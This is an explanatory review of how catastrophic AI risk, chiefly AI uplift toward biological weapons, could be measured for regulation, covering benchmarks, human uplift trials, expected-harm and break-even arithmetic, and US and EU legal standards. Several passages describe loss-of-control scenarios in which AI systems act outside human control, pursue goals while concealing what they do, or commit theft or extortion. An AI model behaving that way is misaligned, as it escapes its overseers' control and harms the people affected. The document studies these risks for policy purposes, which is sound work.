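# Measuring catastrophic AI risk for regulation: what would count as evidence that AI helps people build weapons of mass destruction

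## What is being measured when people speak of catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, or helps people to cause it. The concern is with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which answer scientific questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Debate about regulation centres on the danger that a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and the danger that AI systems might come to act outside human control. Neither has yet produced a catastrophe, so the case for regulating rests on tests, experiments, risk models and forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes how several developers released new models with extra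 safeguards in 2025. They did so because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, a conclusion that falls short of measuring the risk.

People also set very different thresholds for "catastrophic". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, means something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. In a survey of researchers reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the threshold was more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The survey's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times OpenAI's. An estimate that "a catastrophe" has a 1% chance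 means little unless one knows which threshold the estimator had in mind.

### Which weapons, and why mostly biology

In Title 18 of the U.S. Code, Congress defined "weapon of mass destruction" to include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but also any "destructive device", a category that covers ordinary bombs and grenades. The definition has no minimum number of victims, so a home-made bomb that injures nobody can qualify. Writers on AI usually mean only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

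Within that group, most testing concerns biology. OpenAI puts biological evaluations first because the potential severity is higher. A chemical release does most of its damage nearby, whereas a contagious disease can kill people far from the attacker and long after the attack. Nuclear weapons could be as destructive, but a chatbot does little to remove the obstacles to building them. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and the materials and equipment are scarce and legally controlled. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which helps explain why nuclear risk gets lower priority and why little evidence about it is published.

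Another reason concerns who might gain from AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) focuses on epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, partly because such people are among the least able to succeed today and so have the most room to improve. A state with its own weapons scientists might gain less from a model that explains laboratory work, although AI could help it in other ways, and Righetti says state programmes need a separate analysis. The focus on biology is also a limitation, because a finding about one kind of weapon does not carry over to another, and Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention.

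### Misuse and loss of control

When AI helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, the person intends the harm and the model may be working exactly as they wish. Chin therefore classes CBRN risk as intentional, with humans as its source and a competent model as the means. Loss of control, by contrast, can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

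Other definitions are wider. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of laws and policies, includes systems that recursively self-improve, meaning that they use each improvement to make the next. OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's category would therefore cover harms ranging from a single theft by an AI agent to human extinction.

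The two dangers call for different evidence. An experiment in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with a chatbot can help measure whether AI helps people build weapons, but not whether the chatbot would act against its developer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assesses the two dangers separately in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1. On weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy something with catastrophic potential. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a company has said will trigger safeguards. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model has crossed the threshold, and applies the safeguards as if it had. On autonomy, the company considers AI systems that people rely on heavily,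 that have access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals while concealing what they do. Anthropic accepts that this description fits Mythos 5.1, but judges that the new model does not raise the risk above the level it assessed in August 2026.

### Hazard, risk, baseline and uplift

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability and severity of that harm. A river beside a town is a hazard, and the flood risk depends on how often the river overflows, how high the banks are and how many people live behind them. Chin treats a model's weapons-related capability as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and injury and death as the consequence. Under this scheme, a model's high test score measures only the hazard.

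Measuring what AI adds requires a baseline, i.e. the level of performance or risk without the AI system. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or related task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what exists without it. The two are easily confused, but uplift can be large while marginal risk is tiny, e.g. because hardly anybody wants to do the task or because some other obstacle stops everyone who tries.

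The uplift a model shows depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots like today's were in general use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a much more recent baseline for Beam, a model that others can download and run themselves. It judged the chemical weapons risk "Limited" partly because Beam's knowledge was comparable to that of other downloadable models and to publicly available science. The same model could show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and none over recent competitors.

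Both comparisons can be correct because they measure different things. A regulator who wants to know what would change if one company withheld one model needs the recent baseline. But suppose that ten successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous model. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal effect, and only a comparison with a fixed baseline shows that the novice's chance has risen by ten points.

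### From capability to deaths

An AI model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack through a chain of events. The model has some capability, and a person who uses it gains an ability they previously lacked. Someone with that ability then attempts an attack, which succeeds and kills people. Researchers can study each of these steps, but no kind of study covers the whole chain.

Capability is the easiest to test. Evaluators give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and compare its score with that of human specialists. The test is quick and can be repeated with every new release, but nobody in it tries to use the answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous material out of a model. The exercise typically stops once the material appears, and reports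 rarely compare it with what a motivated person could have found through ordinary web search.

To find out what people do with a model, researchers need an uplift study, preferably a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to groups with and without AI, so that differences in the results can be attributed to the AI rather than to the sort of person who chooses to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI alone, because a person who merely passes on the model's answer differs from one who works with it. Researchers can't legally or ethically use actual weapons in these trials, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. One such trial had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. These trials can show whether AI makes people better at the substitute task, but not how many people want to carry out an attack, since the participants are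 volunteers doing what the researchers asked.

Evidence about attempts comes from past attacks and from police and intelligence work, much of it secret. Past attempts are also an uncertain guide to future ones, because more people may try if AI makes success look more likely. The number of deaths depends on factors further removed from the AI model, such as whether a disease spreads and how quickly health authorities respond. Estimates of deaths draw on past epidemics and mathematical modelling.

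A strong result at one point in the chain is therefore compatible with almost any level of risk. A model with a perfect benchmark score adds no deaths if nobody uses it for harm, or if every attacker fails at a step the model doesn't help with. Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is how to convert demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates, and they consider it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

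### Turning the chain into a number

The standard way of summarising the whole chain is expected harm. In its simplest form:

Added expected harm per year = (annual probability with AI − annual probability without AI) × harm if the event occurs

Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the annual probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that the attack would kill 1 million people. The increase of 0.2 percentage points adds 2,000 expected deaths a year (0.002 × 1,000,000). This figure is an average over possible outcomes, and in nearly every year no one would die from such an attack.

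If the size of the event is uncertain, the formula's harm term has to be the average across all possible outcomes, including the rare and enormous ones. This average can be well above the typical case. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change how severe the event is. If AI made the attack in the example twice as deadly as well as more likely, the expected harm would be 6,000 deaths a year with AI (0.3% of 2 million) and 1,000 without it (0.1% of 1 million). The added harm would be the difference, or 5,000 expected deaths a year.

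Uplift studies often report a ratio instead of a difference. The main measure Vaccaro and colleagues propose is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, so a value of 5 means a fivefold improvement. The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks that researchers score in different ways. But it doesn't show the starting point. AI that doubles a success rate may raise it from 1% to 2%, or from 30% to 60%. Among 1,000 people who try, that means 10 more successes in the first case and 300 more in the second.

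If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio of the two groups' success rates becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. That is a reasonable signal to look closer, although in a small trial the zero may be luck. The ratio is less helpful as a measure, because it is infinite whether one person in a hundred succeeds with the model or ninety do. Publishing both groups' success rates avoids this problem, since readers can then calculate the ratio and the difference. Estimating the risk also requires combining the difference with the number of people likely to attempt an attack and the other obstacles they face.

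There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the probabilities in the formula depend heavily on judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. In the survey that Axios reported, 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk and above 20% without them. Other studies use superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, who may know less about biology but more about estimating probabilities. A careful estimate includes a credible interval, a range that the estimator believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Righetti puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, before AI crosses certain capability thresholds, at 0.15%,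 with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold range.

Although the risk is very uncertain, governments need a numerical estimate to weigh it against the burdens of regulation. Developers often don't give one. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse, once its safeguards are in place, as "low, but still not negligible", which may be an honest account of what the company knows but doesn't allow that comparison. Testing takes money and time, and restrictions on biological questions also affect people doing medical research.

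Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the added expected harm. If that harm, expressed in money, is $10 billion a year, the rule prevents $5 billion of it and is worth having. If the harm is $1 billion, the rule prevents $500 million, a quarter of what it costs. An interval as wide as Righetti's could easily contain both cases, and a government would then have to decide how to act without knowing whether the rule is worth its cost.

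## What must a government normally show about a risk before it regulates?

The evidence a government needs before it restricts a dangerous activity depends on which part of the government is acting and under which law. A US agency that writes a major regulation usually has to estimate the regulation's costs and benefits, and the workplace safety agency must also find that a risk is significant. European Union institutions may act while the science is uncertain, but not on conjecture. Legislatures largely set their own standard, and national-security powers often come with fewer requirements than ordinary regulation. Nobody designed these tests for AI, and the leading cases concern an industrial chemical and an antibiotic that were already in wide use and that scientists could study directly.

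### Cost-benefit review in the United States

Since the early 1980s, US presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs of most major regulations against their benefits, according to Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* (2026). Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send their most important draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff. OMB may return a rule to the agency if the analysis is inadequate.

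The 2003 version of OMB's detailed instructions, known as Circular A-4, is in force again. OMB replaced it in November 2023 and applied the new version to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directs OMB to reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so the following month, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms.

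Under that version, an agency estimates what would happen without the rule, compares this baseline with the rule and some alternatives, and expresses the differences in money as far as it can. For a rule that would affect the economy by more than $1 billion, it must also formally analyse how likely the possible costs and benefits are. For a rule against AI-assisted weapons, those probabilities would rest largely on judgement. Where agencies can't put a value on important benefits, the circular directs them to use break-even analysis, which means working out how much a rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs.

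Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes a new regulation must also identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, regardless of the size of the risk, unless the law prohibits this. The order exempts regulations that concern national or homeland security, so an AI rule could avoid this requirement if officials classify it as a security measure. The exemption doesn't release an agency from cost-benefit review. However, *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) describes security rules as largely exempt from that review in practice, partly because analysts struggle with threats whose probabilities and consequences nobody understands well.

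Presidents impose these requirements on their own agencies, and neither executive order gives companies a right they could enforce in court, so a company can't overturn a rule just by showing that the agency departed from Circular A-4. The published analysis may still matter in a lawsuit. Leiserson, who writes about tax and benefit rules, warns that the analysis can give a rule's critics an easy way to attack it.

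### Significant risk and the benzene case

Courts have a larger role when Congress has put a condition in the law that gives an agency its powers. The best-known example is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), often called the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had shown that high exposures cause leukaemia, but OSHA had made no finding that 10 parts per million did so. It relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

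The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that a change could reduce it. The agency bore the burden of proving that a significant risk was more likely than not.

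Stevens illustrated the idea with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. Stevens left it to OSHA to decide, in the first instance, where to draw the line between those odds. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability or wait for workers to die, and it could err towards overprotection as long as reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions.

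OSHA lost because it had not made the required finding; the justices did not decide that the risk was small. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of 1 in 90,000 per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA had rejected the estimate and said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a quantitative risk assessment.

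Despite its fame, the decision has limited authority. Only four of the nine justices, including Stevens, supported the requirement of a significant risk, and only three of those four joined the passage with the odds. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason, that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance. OSHA has still used a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a guide in later rules. In 1981 the court ruled in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* that the same provision on toxic substances does not require OSHA to show that benefits outweigh costs, so an agency can be legally required to find a significant risk without having to pass a cost-benefit test.

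AI developers added extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. The benzene case means that an agency working under a law like OSHA's could not regulate for that reason alone, because failing to prove that something is safe is different from finding that it poses a significant risk.

Stevens's odds are harder to apply here because they describe one person's chance of dying from a steady exposure. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Each resident's chance of dying in it in a given year is about 1 in 7 million, which seems negligible next to one in a thousand. A test based only on individual odds would treat this danger like a minor pollutant, even though the expected toll is 50 deaths a year and a single attack would kill a million people.

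### Precaution in the European Union

European judges have allowed regulators to act on weaker evidence. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned several antibiotics as additives in animal feed. It was concerned that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that this resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which produced one of the antibiotics, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). It argued, among other things, that the institutions had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures before scientists have settled whether a danger is real. The Court of First Instance (2002), now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from the United Nations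 Environment Programme.

The judges also limited the principle. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, the institutions had to assess how likely and how serious the harmful effects would be before acting. They did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious, but they could not base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rested on scientifically unverified conjecture.

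This left room for disagreement among scientists. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that Pfizer's product posed no immediate risk to public health. The court allowed the Council to depart from that advice because the institutions had given reasons of comparable scientific quality.

OSHA and the Council both acted under uncertainty, but OSHA lost in court and the Council won. European institutions did not have to show that a serious risk was more likely than not, and the court specified no probability. For AI, the quality of the scientific support therefore matters more than the size of any estimate. A trial in which novices did better at laboratory tasks with a chatbot would verify part of the route to harm. A scenario based on reasoning alone would be easier to challenge as conjecture. *Pfizer* does not settle how much of the route a regulator must verify.

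### Legislatures and national-security powers

The significant-risk test comes from the wording of one US statute, so Congress can set a different test in another. Stevens acknowledged that for some toxic substances Congress had made the opponents of a rule prove that the substance was safe. Similarly, Congress requires makers of new medicines to show that their products are safe and effective before selling them. It could place the same burden on AI developers, and gaps in the evidence would then count against them instead of the regulator.

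Congress also doesn't have to pass a cost-benefit test before it legislates, because the executive orders that require one apply to agencies, not lawmakers. State legislatures don't have to either, including those that have passed AI statutes. Courts can strike down a statute that violates the constitution, but they don't normally ask whether lawmakers had enough evidence of a risk. EU lawmakers have less freedom, because the courts in Luxembourg can review their measures against general principles of EU law. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

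The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts US export control decisions made under it from most of the usual rulemaking procedures and from the usual judicial review. A company that objects to a decision therefore has little chance of getting a judge to examine the evidence of risk behind it. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. A government's quickest and strongest powers against AI-assisted weapons may thus be the ones that require it to show the least evidence of risk.

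### Break-even analysis when nobody knows the probability

The US Department of Homeland Security has long had to justify rules against attacks whose probability it did not know. One example is its rule on airport body scanners. The department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing the scanners in 2008, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ordered it to hold a public consultation on them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticised the economic analysis that TSA then published, because TSA had not estimated how far the scanners reduced the probability of a successful attack, or even carried out a break-even analysis.

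TSA added a break-even analysis to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), in response to public comments. It divided the cost of the scanners, $204.57 million a year, by the direct losses from one attack to find how many attacks per year the scanners would have to prevent. TSA concluded that the scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 years on the smallest aircraft or one every 23.5 years on the largest. These rates imply direct losses of about $1.1 billion and $4.8 billion per attack, respectively. TSA left out indirect losses, such as damage to the wider economy, so the scanners might break even with fewer attacks prevented.

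The department and the State Department used the same method for a 2008 rule on the documents travellers need at US land and sea borders. GAO's *Documents Required for Travelers Departing From or Arriving in the United States* (2008), a review by Congress's auditor, reports costs of $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion over 14 years, depending on the discount rate. The departments said they could not readily quantify the gain in security, but estimated that shorter queues could be worth $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The rule might therefore have come close to paying for itself even if it stopped no attacks. Safety rules for AI seldom have a side benefit so easy to quantify.

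LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, examined the land-border part of the plan before it became final. They used an insurance model that combines thousands of possible attacks, each weighted by its estimated probability, rather than counting attacks of one kind. With this model, they estimated expected US losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule had to reduce total risk by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. If the true losses were half as large, the necessary reduction would double, to between 14% and 26%. LaTourrette and Willis preferred to measure total risk because attackers may switch to another target when one is protected, and a count of attacks prevented at the first target would miss this.

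The arithmetic is simple enough to apply to an AI rule:

Break-even cut in annual probability = annual cost of the rule ÷ loss if the catastrophe occurs

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $20 trillion in losses. If a regulator values each death at about $13 million, which is in the range US agencies have used, that is equivalent to roughly 1.5 million deaths. The rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 ($1 billion divided by $20 trillion), or 0.005 percentage points.

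This seems very little to ask, but how demanding it is depends on the probability without the rule:

| Annual probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Cannot break even |

Someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 1% chance each year could support the rule even if it hardly works, while someone who puts the annual chance at 1 in 100,000 should reject even a perfectly effective rule unless it has other benefits. Break-even analysis lets a government calculate how much the rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost without first agreeing on a probability. But people who disagree about the probability are likely to disagree about whether the rule can achieve that reduction. Published estimates of attack probability differ widely enough to support opposite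 answers.

### Does the rule work, and can a large enough loss justify anything?

LaTourrette and Willis point out that a break-even figure does not show what a rule will actually achieve. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) extends this criticism to all of OMB's methods, including full cost-benefit analysis, none of which by itself establishes that a rule will produce the expected benefits. TSA, for example, could show that its scanners found non-metallic objects that metal detectors missed, but it relied on what it called a reasonable assumption to conclude that the scanners also discouraged attackers.

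The gap is wider with AI. A rule might make three leading companies block dangerous requests, but an attacker could switch to a model that anyone can download. The companies would bear the cost of the rule, and the probability of an attack might barely change. Regulators would not discover this failure from experience. If the rule is meant to cut an annual probability from 2 in 20,000 to 1 in 20,000, decades without a catastrophe are almost equally likely whether it works or not. The evidence has to come from studying the steps that lead to an attack and testing whether the rule blocks any of them.

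A separate problem is that every rule passes the break-even test if the imagined loss is large enough, however expensive or ineffective the rule is. If the loss in the example rises from $20 trillion to $2,000 trillion, perhaps because the analyst includes the possibility of human extinction and the loss of future generations, the break-even cut falls to 1 in 2 million. No expert can reliably tell a reduction that small from no reduction at all. The same reasoning can also justify both imposing and lifting a restriction on biological AI models. One person may argue that the restriction prevents a catastrophic attack, and another that it delays the vaccine that would stop a catastrophic epidemic, with each assigning a loss of $2,000 trillion to their scenario.

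Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, defended the use of such calculations in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that people find tiny probabilities hard to think about and so tend to neglect very large dangers. He proposed inverse cost-benefit analysis, which reveals the probability that a government's spending implies. If officials refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a measure that would eliminate the risk of a $20 trillion loss, they are acting as if its annual probability were below 1 in 20,000. Scientists can then say whether they find that belief defensible. This helps only if the scientists have some basis for their answer, and the implied probability still depends on the figure chosen for the loss.

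Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, dealt more directly with the fear that large losses will justify anything. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that governments should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they are unlikely, and might reasonably pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. But precautions also cost money and create new dangers, which belong in the same calculation. Sunstein accepted that regulators who cannot assign probabilities at all might concentrate on the worst case, if it is much worse than the others and preventing it would not cause comparably grave losses. This only partly answers the argument for opposite policies, because somebody still has to judge which of the two catastrophes is more plausible.

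In a later article, *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein argued that break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can at least put upper or lower bounds on the unknown quantities. Suppose the evidence showed that the $20 trillion catastrophe had an annual probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and that the rule would stop at least a tenth of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The rule would then cut the annual probability by at least 1 in 10,000, twice what it needs to break even, and the agency could go ahead without a precise estimate of either figure. If the agency can't defend a lower bound above zero for one of the two figures, it can't justify saying that the rule breaks even, however large the loss.

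## Do written tests and planning exercises show that a model is dangerous?

Most of the published evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from two kinds of written work, benchmarks and planning exercises. In a planning exercise, people write plans for a harmful project, some with AI and some without, and experts grade the plans. Both methods are safe and cheap enough to use before a model's release, and companies have relied heavily on them to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a regulator had to show that part of the route to harm was more than conjecture, much of the available evidence would come from these tests and exercises.

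### How models and specialists score on a virology test

The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It concerns practical problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used a format with 4 to 10 statements per question, on which a random guess would be right somewhere between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.)

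Virologists average about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The score looks low for specialists partly because the marking is strict. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question entirely right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

In 2025 the leading model did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Models have since increased their lead over the virologists' 22% average. Anthropic reported a score of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September. But small gaps between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 to four points behind.

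The virologists compared with the model worked alone under a time limit. In their own laboratories, they could ask a colleague, look at the failed experiment and try again the next day. The result also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in 2025 that models had surpassed people with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. But in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on another troubleshooting benchmark, on which experts scored 54%.

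### What novices get out of the models

A model may know the answer to a question that an untrained person would never think to ask. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, therefore tested people and models together. They recruited 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and gave them tasks from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

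Ten of the participants, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions that made up six of the sets. They alternated between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long computer task. People working with AI could consult several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. People working without AI had ordinary web search with no AI summaries. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

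Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They scored 28% against 5% on the virology test, and 41% against 10% on a similar test about human pathogens. Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose from about 0.05 to about 0.21. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. That is still a large effect, but novices with AI got more than four in five questions wrong.

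The exception among the eight sets was a long design exercise, on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, and they suspect this meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, that suggests finding sources is a large part of how AI helps.

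For four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had only the internet. The novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three, including the virology test (28% to 22%) and the pathogen test (41% to 31%), but lower on a test of molecular biology (25% to 33%). The comparison is somewhat biased in the novices' favor, because they had up to 90 minutes for a question on these tests and the experts had at most 30. It also doesn't show how experts with AI would have done. The same ten people answered all the written questions, so the results are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general, although having each person work under both conditions removes many differences between individuals.

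On most question sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, for example, it scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. The novices sometimes ignored good advice, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The novices beat the best model on one set of very difficult general questions, by 28% to 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

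Because of this pattern, a trial with inexperienced users may understate what a model offers to someone who learns to use it well. It may also overstate the risk. If people do best by copying out the model's answer, the test measures very little of their own ability, and in a laboratory somebody would still have to turn that answer into physical work.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they argue from this that current safeguards hardly even reduce dangerous use. The evidence is weak because it comes from an AI system's classification of participants' written comments, and a person who doesn't mention a problem may still have had one. The same analysis also identified refusals by a model in the comments of 22% of participants in the control group, even though that group had no model.

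### Planning exercises from 2024 to 2026

In the early planning exercises, AI made no clear difference. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one for RAND, an American research organisation, and published it as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They divided 36 people, a mix of specialists and people with less experience, into 12 teams of three. Four teams had only the internet, four also had one language model, and four also had another. Experts judged how workable the teams' plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, the average score was slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

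OpenAI's trial of the same year, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 as well as the internet gave somewhat better answers than those who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. These gains were not statistically significant.

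The two studies are now weak evidence that AI adds little, though people have often cited them for that claim. With four teams per condition, RAND could have detected only a very large effect. Its participants also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer restrictions. Most importantly, both studies tested models that are now about three years old. The gains in OpenAI's trial were larger for the biologists than for the students, which is consistent with the point in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that people with some training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

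By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reports that each group had eight to ten people. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The institute examined seven companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

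The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of grades, and it does not mean that an attack became 2.53 times as likely to succeed. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that makes it useless. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Correcting one decisive error may also add only a few marks, even if it greatly raises the chance of success.

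Anthropic's 2026 trial dealt with this problem more directly. The company gave biologists with PhDs, none of whom had worked on weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure that other scientists had already published. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical errors, any of which would guarantee failure.

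The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Average scores on the overall rubric were reportedly 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. Anthropic calls this difference significant but doesn't give the scores in its text. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview still had two critical errors. Anthropic also had the model do the task by itself five times, and it averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the people using it.

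An average of 4.3 errors means that participants got about 76% of the 18 critical points right. If errors were independent, fewer than 1 protocol in 100 would get all 18 right. Anthropic had said in advance that it would regard an average below 1.8 errors as notable, and even at that level about 85% of protocols would contain at least one fatal error. These figures don't translate directly into the chance that a real project would fail, because people can learn from failed experiments and correct their mistakes, which they can't do in a written exercise.

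The trial also shows how noisy results from groups of this size are. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, a full error fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The gap might be due to chance, to differences between the participants, or to the earlier group being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In another exercise, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to work out a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those for earlier models. All ten had the model, so the exercise cannot show how they would have done without it. Anthropic adds that specialists in the field could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, which suggests that the model did not replace their expertise.

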